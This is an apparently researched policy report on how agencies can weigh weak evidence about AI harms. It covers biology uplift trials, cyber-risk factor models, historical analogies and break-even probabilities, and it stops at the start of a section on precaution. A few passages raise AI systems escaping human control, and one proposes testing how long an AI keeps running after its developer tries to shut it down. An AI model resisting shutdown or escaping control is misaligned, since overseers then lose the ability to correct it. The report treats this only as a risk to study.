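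Developers released four new leading models during the trial. METR's article proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every model. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year.

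The forecasters have already predicted the results of repeat trials, with a median forecast that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If an agency paid for a repeat, it would learn about current models and find out whether the experts had overcorrected.

### Larger gains at a computer

Results are very different for work on paper. Zhang's study tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest, and found a fourfold gain in accuracy for those with language models. Experts working without AI had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

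The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that accuracy rose from only about 5% to 17%. The ratio of those figures is 3.4, below the headline estimate of 4.16 but within its 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Most answers were still wrong, so "four times as accurate" sounds more impressive than it should. An agency should always ask for both percentages as well as the ratio.

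The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so the novices were failing to obtain good answers or discarding them. People may get better at this with practice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that considers both studies, suggests that people with university-level training in biology could benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If that is right, trials with novices may miss the people AI helps most.

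The British government's AI Security Institute has reported stronger effects. It found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Writing a plan is closer to Zhang's tasks than to bench work, so this finding does not conflict with the trial by Hong and colleagues. The institute also said that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model, as four people in Hong's trial did. To know whether AI was responsible, an agency would need to know how many novices succeeded with it and how many succeeded without it.

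### Errors in opposite directions

The panels underestimated AI in one biology forecast and overestimated it in another. They expected models to match the best virologists on a written test at least five years later than the models did. They also expected five times as many novices using AI to succeed in the laboratory as actually did. An agency therefore cannot correct expert estimates by moving them all in one direction.

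If an agency decides that experts underestimate AI and doubles their figures, the forecast of 27% for the laboratory trial becomes 54%, which is ten times the true result. If it learns from the trial and divides by five instead, it will make other forecasts worse. Experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave AI's gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad only an 8.6% chance, and dividing by five would have reduced this to 1.7%.

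Both errors could come from assuming that a model can answer hard practical questions only when it is nearly as useful as a skilled colleague. Experts who assume this will expect models to pass the test late and to help novices a great deal once they do. This explanation is tentative, since the evidence is one test and one trial with models from 2025. But it suggests that panels should answer separate questions about when models will pass a test, how many people could then do the practical work, and how much that would change the risk. An agency can then compare each answer with the record of similar forecasts.

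### Breaking a cyber risk into factors

The organisation SaferAI has gone furthest in separating the questions. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they estimate four factors and multiply them:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

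They first estimate each factor without AI, using reports on past attacks and advice from specialists. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score on tests of hacking ability. The table shows an example for an imaginary ransomware threat, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
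| Criminal groups | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $67.5 million | 3.4 |

The damage more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. The marginal risk from AI is $47.5 million a year. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing several steps. If a group has a 40% chance of getting into a network, a 25% chance of then reaching the important files, and a 20% chance of locking them before anyone notices, it succeeds 2% of the time.

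Errors multiply in the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates with AI could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all four were wrong in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 16, and the true damage could range from $4 million to $1.1 billion. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out. The combined factor would then be 2^√4 = 4, and the range would be $17 million to $270 million.

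The errors in these estimates are unlikely to be independent, because someone who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every factor. If the experts set each of the four figures with AI 20% too high, they overstate the damage by a factor of about 2.1. AI would then increase the damage by about 60%, rather than more than tripling it as in the model. Using more factors lets such a bias compound further, although it also gives critics more numbers to check.

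Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of the nine kinds of attack, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Their estimates differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which cannot go above 100%. They also differed more as the tests became harder. The study also used language models to simulate experts, and these often predicted a smaller effect on the quantities than people did.

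In the models, current AI increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree with each other. Agreement with the large Delphi study would not be strong confirmation, because Malcolm Murray is also a contributing author of that study, and many of its contributing authors served on its panel.

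Inferring a change in criminals' success from a test score is the kind of inference that went wrong in biology, but trials can check it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial that the AI Security Institute commissioned to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. In it, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. An agency could replace the experts' guess about success in the formula with the result of such a trial and leave the other factors unchanged, which it could not do with a single estimate such as 0.3%.

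The experts disagreed most about how many criminals will attempt attacks, how often, and how much damage they will do. A trial cannot measure any of these. To estimate them, an agency needs records of real attacks, including failed ones, and a way to tell which attackers used AI.

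## When is a comparison with another technology evidence?

An agency that lacks data about an AI harm can look at how older technologies turned out. People compare AI with nuclear power, the internet, tobacco and genetic engineering, and reach opposite conclusions. Some of these comparisons are useful evidence, but others show only that two technologies have something in common.

### What makes an analogy carry weight

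An analogy uses a familiar case, the *source*, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the *target*. The two share some features, and the argument is that they probably share another. More similarities do not always make an analogy stronger, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembled Antarctica less than it does now, but the case for life on ancient Mars is stronger because freezing temperatures make life harder.

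The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in 1966 that a good scientific analogy requires the shared features to be causally linked to the predicted one in the source, and that the target must not differ from the source in any essential way. Paul Bartha loosened both conditions in 2010. He allowed the link to be statistical as well as causal, and counted a difference as critical only if it removes something the link depends on.

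Hesse's requirement of a known causal connection would have ruled out some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He based this on twelve other properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no causal connection between those properties and the attraction, but his prediction was right. An agency should still ask for a causal connection, because without one it is hard to tell which differences between two technologies matter.

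A series of British legal cases shows how a single difference can defeat an analogy. In 1932 the House of Lords found a ginger beer maker liable to a customer who fell ill from a bottle containing a dead snail. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer could not have inspected the contents. Judges later applied the same principle to a firm whose careless repairs made a lift collapse. Although a crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, they did not apply the principle to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects.

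An analogy can pass both tests and still be wrong. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats does not seem to operate in humans. Hansen and Tickner argue in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that nobody could have known this at the time. "No critical difference" means only that nobody has found one, so ignorance about AI can make a comparison look better than it is.

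*Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* objects that Bartha's test relies on ambiguous words such as "relevant" and "critical". An agency can reduce the ambiguity by making the claimant write out the mechanism step by step. A difference is then critical if it breaks one of the steps.

Even a good analogy seldom provides a numerical estimate. Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that analogies are much weaker than statistical arguments and that people typically use them for subjects they do not yet understand well. Often they show only that an idea deserves investigation. Franklin ended his argument comparing lightning to electricity with "Let the experiment be made", and an agency can usually treat an analogy the same way, as a reason to test the claim.

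### Base rates and the choice of class

To make a numerical estimate of the likelihood of harm, an agency needs a base rate, which requires a defined class of past cases and a count of how they turned out. A single well-understood case can support an analogy because its mechanism may operate again, but one case is not enough to calculate a base rate.

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner describe how officials reasoned from past outbreaks. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, and under another theory, virulent strains came back after sixty or seventy years.

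These patterns rested on very few cases. The eleven-year cycle was based on only two intervals and, taken literally, pointed to 1979, not to the following winter. There was also some direct evidence from British researchers, who gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms. The sample was small, but the volunteers had the virus in question, whereas the historical patterns came from other strains. The government vaccinated about 40 million Americans before it suspended the programme over a rare neurological disease, and the epidemic never came.

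Even with plenty of cases, an agency has to decide which ones to count, a difficulty known as the *reference class problem*. A warning that AI will help someone make a weapon belongs to the class of warnings about new technologies, but also to the classes of warnings by scientists, warnings by a product's own makers, and fears about amateurs having weapons. Each class could have a different base rate, and no rule determines which class is correct.

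The sociologist Allan Mazur studied one clearly defined class of warnings, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. They came from 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had listed. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, a base rate of 58%. If the 31 were a random sample of such warnings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Efforts to attract extra news coverage made no difference.

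An agency could therefore narrow the class to warnings from research institutions, which would fit many AI claims better but leave fewer cases. If it keeps narrowing, the class will eventually contain only AI and have no record. Mazur's cases were also mostly health hazards such as DDT and thalidomide, so the 58% is a poor guide to whether AI systems will escape human control. The agency should choose two or three reasonable classes before counting, and publish the result for each.

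### AI and nuclear power

People use nuclear power to argue both for and against strict rules on AI. The table lists what carries over.

| Nuclear power | AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| One human error or shared fault can defeat several safeguards | People stop checking results, and many products run on one model | Yes |
| Severe accidents can follow years of safe operation | Systems have run for years without a catastrophe | The warning does, but the accident rate does not |
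| Physics explains how a reactor can release radiation | Experts dispute the steps that lead to the gravest harms | No |
| Fuel is scarce and inspectors can trace it | Training needs scarce chips, but anyone can copy a finished model | Only before and during training |
| A reactor takes years to build | Developers release new models every few months | No |

The argument for caution is that reactors also looked safe until they failed. The first row of the table is the strongest support for this argument. In 1975 a US study, the Rasmussen report, estimated that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 had a chance of between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor operates. Hansen and Tickner point out that the estimate left out human error. At Three Mile Island, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An agency can reasonably infer that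 a safety assessment of an AI system will be too optimistic if it ignores how people will use the system, but it can't infer how often AI will fail.

By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner blame mainly rising costs and weak demand for electricity. This history weakens the argument against caution, which holds that fear after the accident stopped the United States from building reactors and left it dependent on fossil fuels. The argument is still right that restricting a technology can keep a more dangerous one in use. But someone who applies it to AI has to say what the more dangerous alternative is, such as human drivers who cause more crashes than an automated system would.

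Nuclear power also appears in proposals for international inspection of AI. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) concludes that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better model if dangerous AI is easy to obtain, and the rules for the internet may be better if the risks are minimal. Choosing between these comparisons therefore depends on facts about AI that an agency can investigate, such as how much computing power a dangerous model needs.

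Early nuclear history may be more useful for studying how governments decide under uncertainty. According to RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*, nuclear energy's future looked as uncertain to the founders of the global nuclear order as AI's does to policymakers today.

### Tobacco, oil and the early internet

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws its main lessons from three histories, one of which is tobacco. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. In public, the companies emphasised uncertainty and supported organisations that called for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first American warning label, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health".

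Oil companies behaved similarly. In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's scientists later projected global warming quite accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. An engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

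These cases are good evidence about how companies can behave. A company that knows more than anyone else about a product's dangers, and profits from doubt about them, has the means and motive to mislead. AI developers are in a similar position, so the comparison supports a duty to disclose test results and let outsiders check them. The California Report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Some commenters on a draft argued that AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models. That difference would be critical if outsiders could see all the important results, but it is weaker while each company decides what to publish.

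The same cases are almost no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. They are famous because the products turned out to be harmful, which independent scientists had shown by other means. The maker of a harmless product would also deny that it was harmful, so a denial by itself is hardly evidence either way. Proof that a company had hidden an alarming test result would be some evidence of danger, because a company with a safe product is less likely to have such a result.

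Casper and colleagues quote three requests for better evidence before the government acts and ask readers to guess which is about AI. The other two come from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965 and a 1990 paper that opposed action on climate change. The three are hard to tell apart, but the AI request could still be reasonable, because people also ask for more evidence when it really is lacking. The doctor's request was unreasonable because the US Surgeon General had formally linked smoking to lung cancer the year before. To use the tobacco comparison against the AI request, an agency would have to show that similarly strong evidence about the AI harm already exists.

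The internet is an example of an early design that became hard to change. Its engineers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. By 1976 researchers had documented 339 computer crimes and were suggesting better security. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the network, and within a day it had disrupted 5% to 10% of them. Many weaknesses remained because so many people already relied on the existing design. The same could happen with AI if, for example, everyone adopts the same insecure method of connecting AI systems to bank accounts. This concern applies less to the models themselves, which developers replace often. The California Report also notes that developers can test AI in isolation and have more control over its release.

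The California Report adds three success stories about pesticides, building codes and seat belts. These cases also involve real hazards, so none of the report's histories can show what happens when a government acts against a harm that would not have occurred.

### Feared harms that did not come

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other scientists called for a pause in some experiments with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and spread cancer. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed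 them over the following years.

No epidemic followed, and the precautions are probably not the main reason, since use of the technique grew enormously as the rules became lighter. By 1982, diabetics were injecting insulin from engineered bacteria. There was also direct evidence from an experiment in which government scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The mice hardly ever became infected.

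Asilomar is a good example of how to handle a speculative harm claim, because the scientists paused, tested the danger and then adjusted the rules. It is weaker evidence that fears about AI will also prove exaggerated. Laboratory bacteria do badly in the outside world, but a copied AI model works as well on a criminal's computer as on its developer's. The early fears also mainly concerned accidents, so their failure to come true is little evidence about deliberate misuse.

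Genetically modified crops have been on sale since the 1990s. Critics feared that they would make people ill, but in 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that they were riskier to eat than conventional crops. Testing may have helped, since one company abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut gene after tests showed that it could trigger nut allergies. However, the crops contributed to a problem that an agency watching only for illness would have missed, as weeds evolved resistance to the weedkiller that farmers sprayed on the crops.

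The year 2000 computer bug shows why it is hard to recognise a harm that people have prevented. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency thinks there is a 50% chance that such a danger is real. If it is real, the chance of serious failures is 80% without repairs and 8% with them. If it is not real, nothing will go wrong. A quiet New Year after repairs then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, which lowers the probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 48%. Without repairs, the ratio would be 0.2 and the probability would fall to 17%.

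Better evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired. When engineers set computers' clocks forward to test their programs, some programs failed. One unrepaired program in an English hospital laboratory miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. This suggests some spending was unnecessary, although those countries may have benefited from software that others had fixed. An AI regulator can create similar evidence by testing models with their safeguards switched off, or by introducing a rule in stages and comparing firms with and without it.

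### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. To check this, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected cases that someone had described as overreactions (*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, 2007). Hansen and Tickner's later account lists 88 of them.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
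|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu, a feared return of a maize disease in 1971, and American regulators' reluctance to approve food irradiation. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed harms, and that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

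Four in 88 can't be treated as the rate at which precautionary rules turn out to be false alarms, because most of the cases came from a few critics' books. Hansen and Tickner cite one of them, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, for 28 of the 88. The critics probably picked famous controversies and left out needless rules that nobody fought over. The collection shows that these critics were often wrong about their own examples, but not that missed harms are more common than false alarms, because nobody counted missed harms in a comparable class.

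The share of false alarms also depends on how they are defined. Hansen and Tickner counted an alarm as false only when there was high confidence that the suspected harm did not exist, which can take decades to establish. They classed genetically modified organisms as a disputed case. If all 32 disputed harms turned out not to exist, the share of false alarms would rise from 5% to 41%. They also left out alarms that led to no regulation, although the false claim about the MMR vaccine reduced vaccination in Britain without any government action.

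In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that the review called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Cox says it treated, for example, deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but think their main finding would still hold. An agency should not use the 5% figure as a base rate for AI.

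### Putting a comparison to the test

An agency can ask anyone who relies on a comparison to do the following:

1. State exactly what the comparison is meant to show. "AI is like tobacco" could be a claim about companies' honesty or about the danger of their product.
2. Describe the mechanism in the source case, with evidence that it caused the outcome.
3. Name the difference that would defeat the comparison, and say what is known about it.
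4. Put the best comparison for the opposite conclusion through the same steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a clearly superior rival as one of the things that can defeat an analogy.
5. If the comparison supplies a number, define the class of cases before counting them.

The table applies the second and third steps to four of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Mechanism | Difference that would defeat it |
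|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power: catastrophe can follow years of safety | One error or fault defeats several safeguards | AI failures stay small enough for people to correct |
| Recombinant DNA: the feared accident may never happen | Laboratory bacteria survive badly outside | AI systems work just as well outside the developer's control |
| Tobacco: companies may hide what they know | They control the evidence and profit from doubt | Outsiders can run the same tests and publish the results |
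| Year 2000 bug: precautions may explain the lack of harm | Engineers repaired the faults in time | Unprotected systems cause no harm either |

If two opposing comparisons both survive these steps, the agency could investigate why they disagree. It should not choose the more familiar one or average them. For example, nuclear power and recombinant DNA lead to different conclusions about AI accidents largely because a damaged reactor can do great harm outside its operators' control, while escaped laboratory bacteria mostly die. The agency could therefore commission tests of how long an AI system can keep operating after its developer tries to shut it down, and how much damage it could do in that time.

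## When is a weak probability enough to act on?

Expert estimates and past cases often give an agency a probability that it doesn't trust, but it must still choose between acting and waiting. The probability needed to justify a measure depends on how much of a burden the measure would impose and how much harm it would prevent, so the same weak estimate can be enough for one measure and far too low for another.

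### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm would cause a loss *L*, and a measure that costs *C* would avert a share *s* of it. If the harm has probability *p*, the measure saves *p* × *s* × *L* on average. It is worth taking if this exceeds its cost, which means

*p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the harm would cause $100 billion in losses, and that compulsory outside testing of AI models would cost $200 million and prevent a fifth of those losses. If the harm would otherwise occur, testing saves $20 billion. The cost is 1% of that, so the agency should require testing if it thinks the probability of harm is above 1%. The cost has to include both what companies spend on complying and the benefits people lose when useful products are delayed.

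When an agency acts on a probability of harm just over 1%, about 99 in 100 such decisions will be false alarms. Each false alarm wastes the $200 million spent on testing, but each missed harm costs the public $19.8 billion more than testing would have. A false alarm therefore does not prove that the decision to act was bad.

Other measures against the same harm have very different thresholds.

| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Break-even probability |
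|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $5 million | 1% | 0.5% |
| Outside testing | $200 million | 20% | 1% |
| Ban on the riskiest models | $10 billion | 50% | 20% |

The 20% threshold applies when the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing. If the agency could require testing instead, a ban would cost an extra $9.8 billion to avert an extra $30 billion in harm, so a probability of about 33% would be needed to justify it. An estimate of 2% is enough for testing but much too low for a ban, so it is pointless to argue over whether 2% is "high" without specifying the measure.

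The share of the loss that testing would avert is often the least certain number in the formula, although people argue much more about the probability. If that share is only a twentieth, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%.

### What it is worth to find out first

Suppose the probability of harm is either 0.3% or 1.5%, and the agency considers these equally likely. The average is 0.9%, so testing would save $180 million on average and cost $200 million. If the agency had to make a final decision today, it should not require testing.

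But the agency might do better by finding out which figure is right. If it is 1.5%, testing saves $300 million, a net gain of $100 million. If it is 0.3%, testing would save only $60 million, so the agency decides against it and gains nothing. The average gain is $50 million. This is the *value of information*, meaning how much doing a study first improves the decision on average, and it is the most the agency should pay for a study that settles the question.

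Real studies are less reliable. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth $26 million, but one that is right 60% of the time is worth only $2 million, about what the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost. A study that is right less than about 58% of the time is worth nothing, because the average probability stays under 1% even after an alarming result.

When someone asks an agency to wait for more research, the agency can ask which result would change its decision, how likely that result is, and when it would arrive. If no plausible result would change the decision, waiting for the research only delays it.

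### Why reversible measures need less evidence

Suppose the agency can require testing now and repeal the requirement if a study shows that the probability is 0.3%. Repeal would save $150 million of the $200 million cost, because that money would not yet have been spent. If the probability is 1.5%, the agency still gains $100 million. If it is 0.3%, the agency loses $50 million, ignoring the small protection in the meantime. At even odds, the average gain is $25 million, so requiring testing now is better than never requiring it.

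The measure now breaks even at a one-in-three chance that the higher figure is right, which is an average probability of harm of 0.7%. Being able to repeal the measure has lowered this threshold from 1%.

The agency could also wait for the study and act afterwards. Waiting is worth $50 million, minus the value of the protection lost in the meantime. At even odds, acting now is better only if the delay would cost more than $25 million on average, net of any savings. Temporary measures are therefore most useful against harms that could occur before the evidence is available.

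Permission can be harder to reverse than a restriction. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can keep a copy, but a government that delays publication can still allow it later. However, the delay achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence according to how severe the possible errors are, how they are distributed, whether they can be undone, and what alternatives exist.

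### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Almost everyone in the debate over AI regulation says that policy should follow evidence. The case for waiting combines three premises:

1. Costly rules need strong evidence.
2. The evidence for the gravest AI harms is weak.
3. Governments can wait for better evidence to arrive.

In their article, the 17 researchers rely on the first premise when they ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, goes further in an essay that Casper and colleagues quote, opposing any departure from existing regulation until people understand AI's marginal risk. The break-even formula partly supports the first premise, since a measure that costs ten times as much needs ten times the probability if it averts the same loss. But cheap measures may need very little evidence,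 and Casado's standard would rule them out too.

Casper and colleagues accept that the evidence is weak but argue it is also biased. They cite a review of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers overwhelmingly emphasized performance over user rights or ethical principles. Another study found that many tests meant to measure whether AI is harmless mostly reflected how capable it was. The weakness of the evidence may therefore partly result from what researchers chose to study and how they measured it.

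The third premise is the most doubtful. Companies have a reason not to write down evidence of danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer who reports a possible design fault by email may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Unless the law requires such records, a careful company creates evidence against itself that a careless one avoids creating. Evidence may also go unfound until someone has a reason to look for it. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to check.

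Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of regulation. A *substantive measure* limits what firms may build or release, such as a ban on a food ingredient. A *process measure* makes firms test, record or report, such as a requirement to print nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive measure, but they see it as a reason to adopt process measures sooner. They propose 15 process measures, including registration of leading models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

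Rishi Bommasani, the first author of the 17 researchers' article, has since taken a similar position with other researchers. They want policy to be based on evidence and to produce more of it through testing before release, greater disclosure, monitoring of models in use, and legal protection for outside researchers. Both sides of the original dispute would thus support many of the same process measures, but they still differ over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a model.

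One objection is that 15 new duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to carry out some of the most demanding, such as risk assessments. This reply applies less to smaller firms. Another objection is that process measures lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information collected through the process measures persuaded officials, which is the purpose of collecting it.

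They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", but a process measure can still cost more than it is worth. In the earlier example, the reporting rule cost $80 million and settling the question was worth $50 million, so the rule would also have to make companies more careful or help with other decisions to justify its cost. It would not help with other decisions if nobody at the agency had time to read the reports.

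### Can extinction probabilities guide policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to using estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here.

There are three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, but none is similar enough. The second is to calculate from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is to use personal judgement, but experts disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter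 put it at 0.25% or less.

One argument against relying on a forecaster's track record is that ordinary scoring barely detects exaggeration of very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Reliably showing that the first is better under a standard scoring rule would take about 100 million forecasts.

That number is large because the two forecasters answer different questions, mostly about fairly common events. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. An agency could therefore test whether forecasters overestimate the chances of rare events in general, but it could not assume that someone who judges rare floods or bankruptcies well also judges extinction well.

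Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a restriction on people's freedom is legitimate only if the government can explain the reason for it, and that a probability estimate reasonable people can reject is not an adequate reason. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that work across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

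Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words such as "negligible" are harder to check than numbers. One of Hickman's own examples accidentally illustrates the second point, since it contains a mistake that nobody could have found if the estimates had been given only in words. A sceptic gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance and a severe AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the cyberattack scenario alone makes extinction ten times as likely as the sceptic's total estimate.

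Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion, when some commentators still predicted that Russia would not invade. But success at forecasting a war a few weeks ahead is weak evidence that forecasts of extinction are reliable.

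A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. If nobody can estimate the risk of extinction, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restrictions would probably increase it. The reader also asked whether policies should do some good if the risk is high, and not only if it is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit others' freedom. That is a defensible view about liberty, but where the burden of proof falls does not affect the size of the risk.

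Another reader pointed out that even a reliable forecast of extinction would not be enough to judge a policy. Regulators also need to estimate how much the policy would change the risk, and a probability alone does not show which precautions the forecaster assumed. One can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, but nobody knows what "no intervention" would mean for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

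The break-even formula lets an agency use an unreliable probability estimate cautiously. The agency can calculate the threshold first, then check whether all the credible estimates fall on the same side of it. If they do, the agency does not need to know which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong when the estimates fall on both sides, because the decision then depends on a number that nobody can defend.

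### Measures that help even if the risk is small

Kapoor and Narayanan develop their alternative in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They would require stronger justification for a measure the more it anticipates harm that has not occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on releasing capable models could do all three. They also expect such a ban to work poorly because rivals can match the leading models within months, which would force governments to keep tightening controls.

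They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against biological attacks, for example, governments could screen orders for synthetic genetic material and track dangerous supplies. These precautions work whether or not the attacker used AI. If a measure also brings a benefit *B* that does not depend on the AI harm, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*C* − *B*) / (*s* × *L*)

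Suppose screening costs $200 million, prevents $150 million of harm unrelated to AI, and would avert a fifth of a $100 billion loss from AI-assisted attacks. Screening is then worth adopting if the probability of that loss is above 0.25%. The agency should adopt it whether the probability is 0.3% or 1.5%, so it can act before settling which estimate is right.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience needs many public bodies to cooperate, which the US government does badly. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. An agency should therefore estimate how much of a loss its government's actual efforts would prevent, which may be much less than a well-run programme could. It is also unclear how much resilience would help if AI systems escaped human control.

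In November 2026 the two camps partly joined. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation and set out a shared position. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They want resilience to become central, with the alignment of AI systems as one of many defences. They accept that slowing change can gain valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

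They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly whether it can do open-ended research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. These tests are a practical example of value of information, because people who disagree about how likely very rapid progress is can agree on what to measure.

### The precautionary principle

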